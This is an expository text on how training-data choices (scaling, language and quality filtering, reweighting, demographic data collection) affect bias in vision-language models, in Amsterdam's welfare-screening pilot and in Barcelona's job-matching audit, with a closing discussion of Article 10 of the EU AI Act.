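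These tests made the models choose from a strange list of labels that had no neutral option such as "man". Birhane and colleagues acknowledge in the follow-up that other labels or models could easily reverse the results, and that training settings probably mattered too. According to the models' names, the large model with more data also processed about 32 billion pairs in training, while the large model with less data processed about 13 billion. The follow-up gives conflicting accounts of whether large models used "human being" more or less often after scaling. The two papers show that a model can score better on a standard test while a racist association grows much stronger, but they don't establish that the amount of data was the cause.

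Models in *DataComp* almost never classified faces as non-human, but on one set of faces they mistook 20.7% of Black men for women. In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) found that the larger a CLIP model's dataset, the more closely its biased first impressions of faces resembled those of humans.

### One score for everyone

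Developers often justify larger datasets with *scaling laws*, which are learning curves for large models. Diaz and Madaio (2024) argue in *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* that a single measure can hide losses for some communities. Suppose 90% of a model's users belong to one community and 10% to another. If more data raise the share of good answers from 80% to 86% for the larger community but lower it from 70% to 60% for the smaller one, the average across all users still rises from 79% to 83.4%.

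Reporting results for each group would reveal this loss, but it wouldn't resolve Diaz and Madaio's second objection, that communities may disagree about what a good answer is. The more people a model serves, the more of these disagreements there are likely to be among them, and a measure chosen by one community may be wrong for another. Diaz and Madaio's argument is conceptual, and they did not test how often scaling makes results worse for a community.

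An experiment on English-only filtering tests the first objection. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) trained models of the same size on 10 billion image-text pairs each. One version used only pairs with English captions, another used pairs in all languages, and a third used pairs in all languages with the captions translated into English. They trained each version three times, and the table shows the average accuracy.

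| Test | English only | All languages | All, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |
| Household objects in 63 countries | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |

A developer who looked only at ImageNet would keep the English filter. With that filter, accuracy on the household objects is 29.9% for homes with a monthly income below $200 and 62.4% for the richest homes, a gap of 32.5 points. With translated captions from all languages, the gap is 27.4 points. Part of this change was a loss of accuracy for homes in North America and Europe. Translation produced most of the gain in average accuracy on household objects, since adding the other languages untranslated raised it by only 0.3 points.

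Quality filters can have a similar effect even within one language. Wang and colleagues used CLIP to select 5 billion English pairs, which gave better results on Western tests than an equally large random sample of English pairs, but worse results on tests of cultural diversity. A filter trained on multilingual web data also reduced performance on the cultural diversity tests, so CLIP's training data was not the only cause.

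### Whose text the filters remove

Text filters can remove harmful material and make minorities less visible at the same time. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, reviewed 55 technical reports on language models, tested the filters they describe, and found both effects.

A later audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), ran four filters on sentences from Common Crawl to see which mentions of people they flag. A list of banned sexual words flagged 76.8% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. It flagged 61.4% of mentions of women and 47.3% of mentions of men. A list of slurs flagged mentions of transgender people slightly less often than mentions of cisgender people.

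These rates cover only the 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had flagged, so they are a poor guide to the share of all mentions a developer would lose. They do show how much the choice of filter matters. Among flagged sentences that mentioned Central Americans, the list of sexual words caught 99.3%, while two classifiers caught 8.1% and 0.4%.

Two students then read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that filters had flagged. One of those sentences was about the hostile reception of a Black woman who sang about sex in the early 1970s. The researchers chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so the filters' error rate on ordinary text may be lower.

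Filters may also penalize dialects, and not only the subjects people write about. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, studied African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar, in 12 collections of training text. A classifier found it in 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in most of the collections, but in only 0.0009% of documents in one limited to educational text. C4, a widely used collection, has one version filtered with a list of banned words and one without that filter. By the paper's counts, the filter removed 37% of the documents classified as African American Language but only 8% of all documents.

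Deas and colleagues also tested 16 newer filters on equal numbers of web texts in African American Language and in the English associated with white Americans. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the texts in African American Language.

The classifier that sorted the texts weakens this evidence. When three native speakers checked a sample from C4, they found features of African American Language in only 23% of the texts about which the classifier was most confident. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names, which a quality filter should arguably remove. The web test used texts with similarly high scores, so some of the measured preference may reflect justified filtering of low-quality text.

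Keeping more of these documents would not necessarily represent speakers of the dialect better. The annotators thought 51% of the C4 texts containing features of the dialect were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating the dialect to sell things. Deas and colleagues recommend choosing sources carefully and involving speakers in the choice. Most of the filters rated transcripts of real conversations above song lyrics and social media posts, but such transcripts are scarce online.

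### Balancing the data and fine-tuning the model

A developer can also change the mix of data after filtering. Wang and colleagues raised the share of seven rare languages to 1% each. For Maori, this meant showing the model each pair about a thousand times as often. Results improved considerably for the rare languages and fell slightly for common ones.

Removing stereotypes is harder, because it involves changing how often things appear together. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, trained more than 150 models to see what balancing can do. They looked at two biases. *Representation bias* is a tendency to favour one group when an image gives no reason to, such as preferring "man" to "woman" for a picture of a car. *Association bias* links a group with something else, such as an occupation. They measured it as

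association bias = average over occupations of |score for images of men − score for images of women|

Suppose a model gives "pilot" an average score of 0.30 for men and 0.10 for women, and "nurse" 0.05 for men and 0.25 for women. The scores for men and women differ by 0.20 for each occupation, so the association bias is 0.20. The measure resembles demographic parity, except that it compares groups on occupation scores instead of decisions.

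Balancing the numbers of men and women in the data, and breaking the link between gender and occupation, reduced both biases. The researchers also tried breaking the links between gender and related objects, such as computers and briefcases, in case a model used these to connect men with certain jobs. This reduced representation bias further but left association bias higher than the simpler balancing had. They suggest that the extra requirements conflicted with the original ones, because no set of weights could satisfy them all.

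Balanced data tended to help models classify images but made them worse at matching images with captions. With a better model and a quality filter, balancing raised ImageNet accuracy from 77% to 77.5% and one measure of caption matching from 86% to 87%. But Wang and colleagues found that quality filters like this one can make models worse at recognizing images from outside the West.

Few lenders or hospitals can afford to repeat pretraining, so it matters whether later training can remove these biases. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller or more specialized dataset. To simulate this, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues switched between original and balanced data partway through training. Representation bias depended mainly on the last data used, even when that was only the final 10% of training. Association bias depended on how much of the training used balanced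 data, regardless of the order. A short round of fine-tuning can therefore stop a model from treating people as men by default, but it will leave most of the link between men and management in place.

Gaps in recognition can also survive fine-tuning. Pouget and colleagues found that models pretrained only on English captions still did worse on tests of cultural diversity after fine-tuning on worldwide data. But models pretrained on worldwide data and then briefly fine-tuned on English captions matched or beat the English-only models on standard tests, and kept an advantage on images from the rest of the world.

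## Data choices in systems put to use

Most of the experiments so far tested a remedy on records set aside from the training data. Once a system is in use, it handles new applicants, staff can overrule it and managers can switch it off. Few organizations publish enough to show whether a remedy still works under those conditions. Amsterdam did so for a model that screened welfare applications.

### Amsterdam's screening model

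When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may request bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check, a model meant to take over the first screening and send investigators fewer applications, with a larger share of them containing errors.

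The model scored each application on 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses. It left out gender, nationality and age, and its designers avoided postcodes because they can reveal ethnicity. It learned from 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' technical account, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, describes two weaknesses in these data. The label "investigation-worthy" depended on staff judgement, and the city admitted that staff could interpret it differently. The files also covered only people already chosen for investigation. More than half were labelled investigation-worthy, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people on welfare.

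The city measured fairness by the *false positive share*, the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group, because it wanted the same share of each group to face needless investigations. This measure is practical when outcomes are known only for some people, since it requires outcomes only for those the model flags. The usual false positive rate also requires knowing how many of the people who weren't flagged had made no mistake.

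The table shows results for the original model by nationality.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants do worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants do worse on the last. The second row divided by the third gives the share of each group with nothing to investigate, which was 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for non-Dutch applicants. The base rates, meaning the shares with something to investigate, were 47% and 60%. Because these rates differ, Chouldechova's equation implies that only a perfect model could treat the two groups equally on every measure.

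The city's own measure also depends on the label, which comes from staff checks. If staff were wrong about a tenth of the flags they confirmed for non-Dutch applicants, the false positive share for that group would be 21.2% instead of 17.7%.

### What reweighting changed

Before using the model, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had investigators recheck the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. The city also examined its caseworkers, which organizations rarely do, and found that they instead wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

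The city then reweighted the training data. Among files labelled investigation-worthy, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to the others. Among the remaining files, it did the reverse. Suppose that 60 of 100 non-Western files and 140 of 300 Western files are labelled investigation-worthy, so that half of all files have the label. A standard version of the method counts each of the 60 as 0.83 of a file and each of the other 40 non-Western files as 1.25, so both sets add up to 50. It counts each of the 140 as 1.07 and each of the other 160 Western files as 0.94, so both sets add up to 150. After weighting, half of each nationality group has the label, so the label is no longer linked to nationality.

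That link could come from prejudiced caseworkers or from a real difference in mistakes, perhaps because the forms are harder for people who read little Dutch. Reweighting removes the link in either case, but it doesn't correct any individual label. Sariola and colleagues tested a similar method, equalizing base rates, on hiring data. It appeared to work until they measured the result against repaired labels.

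On the 2021–22 applications, the change made the false positive shares for Western and non-Western applicants almost equal, as the city wanted. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the difference between men and women remained. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and their disadvantage in false positive rates grew (last row of the table). The city had not included parenthood in its bias analysis.

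Before the pilot, the city stated in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that, for almost all sensitive characteristics, the model treated groups more equally than the city's existing process did.

### The live pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. The table shows which group was more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage.

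| | By nationality | By gender |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, 2021–22 applications | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, 2021–22 applications | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, 2023 pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The journalists also found that the model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and that about the same share of its flags proved justified. According to the city's more favourable account on openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive.

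Chance may explain part of the disagreement about bias. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would be 12.2%. The difference of 2.2 percentage points would have a standard error of 1.6, so it could be due to chance. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the same 22% gap would be 4.4 points with a standard error of 2.1, which chance would seldom produce. Results for smaller groups would be less certain.

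The accounts also differ on whether the pilot allowed a comparison with caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced their screening, while the joint investigation describes a person reviewing the same applications. According to the register entry, an enforcement employee checked each application the model flagged. If that was the only review, the pilot could show which flags were wrong but not how many faulty applications the model missed.

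The number of flags probably rose because positive labels were far more common in the training files than among ordinary applications, which made the model's scores too high for the applicants it scored in use. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, because both the weights and the applicants differed between the original model's results on the 2021–22 applications and the reweighted model's results in the pilot. Staff also decided which flags were wrong, so a change in their judgement would look the same in the figures as a change in the model's errors. The city could have separated these causes by scoring the pilot applications with both models and investigating a random sample of all applicants, including those neither model flagged.

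### Why the city stopped

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The city council agreed the following April. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on consultants. It had earlier projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

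The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and advocates, called for an end to the project in March 2022. It considered using so much personal data disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Its criticism led the city to remove some data, including age, from the model. Hans de Zwart, a researcher who advised the city, warned that reweighting by nationality could leave migrant women worse off without anyone noticing. He also argued that the city had not shown that it needed the model.

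After the pilot stopped, caseworkers resumed the screening, and the city had measured their bias but not corrected it. In 2024, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a letter to the council, announced a trial that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. Random checks provide outcomes for people whom nobody suspected, which the 3,400 training files lacked. This improves the labels, but it also means investigating some people who did nothing to prompt it.

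### Seven stages in Barcelona

Amsterdam's model was open to inspection. In Barcelona, a public employment agency relied on search software that neither the agency nor its auditor could examine. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited Barcelona Activa, which uses a commercial platform called TalentClue to find candidates for employers. The data covered about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. The process has seven stages:

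1. An employer submits a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to one analyst.
3. The analyst turns the requirements into filters and keywords.
4. The platform searches the candidate database.
5. The platform returns the profiles that match.
6. The analyst reviews them and draws up a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews candidates and decides.

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. A check of only these two figures would find no problem, but the shortlists show a different pattern. The last column divides the women's rate by the men's, and American regulators treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign.

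| Type of vacancy or candidate | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.5% | 9.4% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% | 0.79 |
| Salary over €24,000 | 6.7% | 8.1% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.1% | 11.7% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.0% | 11.9% | 0.76 |
| Candidates aged 46–55 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 0.77 |

Overall figures can hide such differences when women and men are considered for different jobs. Suppose 80% of women's entries were for part-time work and 80% of men's were for full-time work. At the rates in the table, analysts would shortlist 11.5% of women and 11.8% of men, even though women would be far less likely than men to be shortlisted for a full-time job.

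Analysts also matched women to vacancies with lower pay. The average minimum salary was €16,492 for women and €17,639 for men, and it was lower for women in 15 of 20 sectors. In real estate and architecture, women made up 27% of matched candidates but only 14.6% of those shortlisted.

Men's overall shortlisting rate was 11.9%, higher than their rate in any of the three salary bands, so the bands must leave out many entries. One person can appear in many entries, so the usual significance tests understate the uncertainty. The apparent equality in hiring is uncertain because the agency does not systematically collect employers' decisions.

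### Candidate data, discretion and secrecy

The audit could not determine how much of the gap came from the candidates, the analysts or the platform. The agency's data contained nothing about skills, qualifications or work experience, so Galdón-Clavell could not compare women and men who were equally suited to a job. The data also included no candidates aged 55 and over, although people of that age make up 15.6% of the city's labour force. They may not have registered, the search process may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them from the file.

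Analysts had wide discretion. The platform lets them filter by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether they did, and the agency kept no record of their keywords or their reasons for rejecting a profile. An analyst who searched for "recent graduate" might exclude older people without meaning to, and auditors would later find only the shortlist.

The vendor did not disclose how the platform matches and ranks profiles, how much weight it gives each fact, or whether it had been tested for unequal results. The agency also could not see which candidates a search had left out. If the agency had saved the filters and keywords, it could have repeated old searches with one filter removed and counted who appeared. This would have shown the effect of the analyst's choices even if the ranking method stayed secret.

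The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to under 1.3 in 2022, with no documented retraining or deliberate correction. The overall shortlisting rate also fell, from about 18% to 9%, but this does not explain the whole change. If men had the higher rate in both years and the two groups were equally large, the ratio of women's rate to men's rose from about 0.69 to 0.87. An audit in either year would have been a poor guide to the gap in the other.

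### Collecting data on group membership

Both audits required data on who belonged to which group, which most organizations do not have. Andrus and Villeneuve describe several reasons in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (2022). European privacy law allows organizations to collect data on race, religion or sexuality only under strict conditions. Company lawyers often advise against collecting such data unless a law requires it, partly because a company that discovers discrimination and has no plan to correct it may face a lawsuit. Customers may also distrust a lender that asks about their ethnicity.

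An organization can find out people's demographic group by asking them, paying someone to label them from photographs or documents, or inferring it from other data with a statistical model. Asking gives the most accurate answers, but many people decline. Labelling can fill the gaps, but it is less accurate and is expensive for large datasets, and some characteristics, such as sexuality, can't be determined from a face. Inference is cheap and common but is the most error-prone method when used alone. People may never learn that an organization has labelled them or inferred their group.

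Errors in group membership can hide part of a gap. The invented lender approves 90% of the 80 reliable borrowers in group A and 60% of the 60 in group B. If it has to guess people's groups and mislabels a random fifth of each, the borrowers it labels A will be 64 people from A and 12 from B, and 85% of them will get a loan. Those it labels B will be 48 people from B and 16 from A, and 67.5% of them will get one. The lender will measure a gap of 18 points, when the true gap is 30.

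Categories that are recorded correctly may still be the wrong ones to test. Amsterdam explains in its letter that it does not ask welfare applicants about their religion or origin, to keep such information from influencing decisions. Its tests could use nationality and country of birth, but a child of migrants who was born in the Netherlands and has only a Dutch passport counts as Dutch on both. Children of migrants were among the main victims of an earlier Dutch scandal, in which the government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud.

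Some methods look for unequal treatment without data on which groups people belong to. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) tested one on a risk profile that the Dutch student finance agency used between 2012 and 2023 and that contributed to indirect discrimination. As with the discovered groups of X-ray patients described earlier, someone still has to find out who is affected and whether the difference in treatment is unjustified.

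Collecting the data also creates risks for the people it describes. Someone could use it to discriminate against them, or a company could reuse it for purposes they never agreed to. Andrus and Villeneuve add that collecting more data in the name of fairness can expand surveillance of marginalized groups, and that fixed categories can misrepresent people. They want organizations to settle these questions before collecting data and to give the people concerned a say, but they do not reject collection altogether.

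An audit needs far less of this information than separate thresholds do, because a test sample is enough. A lender could therefore ask a sample of borrowers to volunteer the information and keep it from loan officers, though borrowers who volunteer it may differ from those who refuse.

### A dataset built on consent

FHIBE, a set of photographs that Sony AI released in November 2025, is an example of more careful data collection. It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. Participants gave informed consent, were paid and can withdraw their images. They reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry, so nobody had to guess these from a face.

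Sony built the dataset mainly to test models for bias. It can reveal gaps in performance between groups, as the Gender Shades audit did before companies updated their products, but it is too small to supply the training images that might close them. It includes an average of about 24 people per country, which is too few to give precise results for most countries.

This approach is hard to copy for loans or welfare. A test set can use photographs of volunteers, but auditing a lender requires data on real applicants and their later repayments. Consent also means less when people may think that refusing puts a benefit they need at risk. An organization therefore needs a legal basis that does not depend on applicants feeling free to refuse, and strict limits on how it uses their answers.

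### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act treats many systems used in hiring, lending and public benefits as high-risk. Article 10 requires their training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. The data must have statistical properties suited to the people on whom the system will be used, and must take account of the place and setting of use. Providers must also check the data for likely biases and gaps.

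These rules do not yet apply to high-risk systems. Galdón-Clavell reports that amendments agreed in May 2026 moved the compliance deadline to December 2, 2027.

Amsterdam's training data would have raised questions under nearly every part of the article. The files came from the right city, but they covered people already under investigation rather than all applicants, and their labels depended on individual judgement. The article sets no minimum number of records and no maximum gap between groups. "Representative" data also need not be proportional to the population, since Rolf and colleagues found that a small group's best share of the training data is often larger than its share of the population.

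As adopted in 2024, Article 10 also allows providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including artificial or anonymized records, would be inadequate. Providers must restrict access and reuse, keep the data from other parties, document why they need it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. Gender, age and nationality are not sensitive data in this legal sense, so Amsterdam's tests by nationality would not have needed the exception.

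The exception was written for providers, the companies that develop or sell a system. In Barcelona, the provider would be the vendor, if its software counts as AI under the Act. But the agency holds the records of whom its analysts shortlisted, and only the vendor knows how the search works. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the exception to organizations that use such systems, as part of the package that led to the 2026 amendments.
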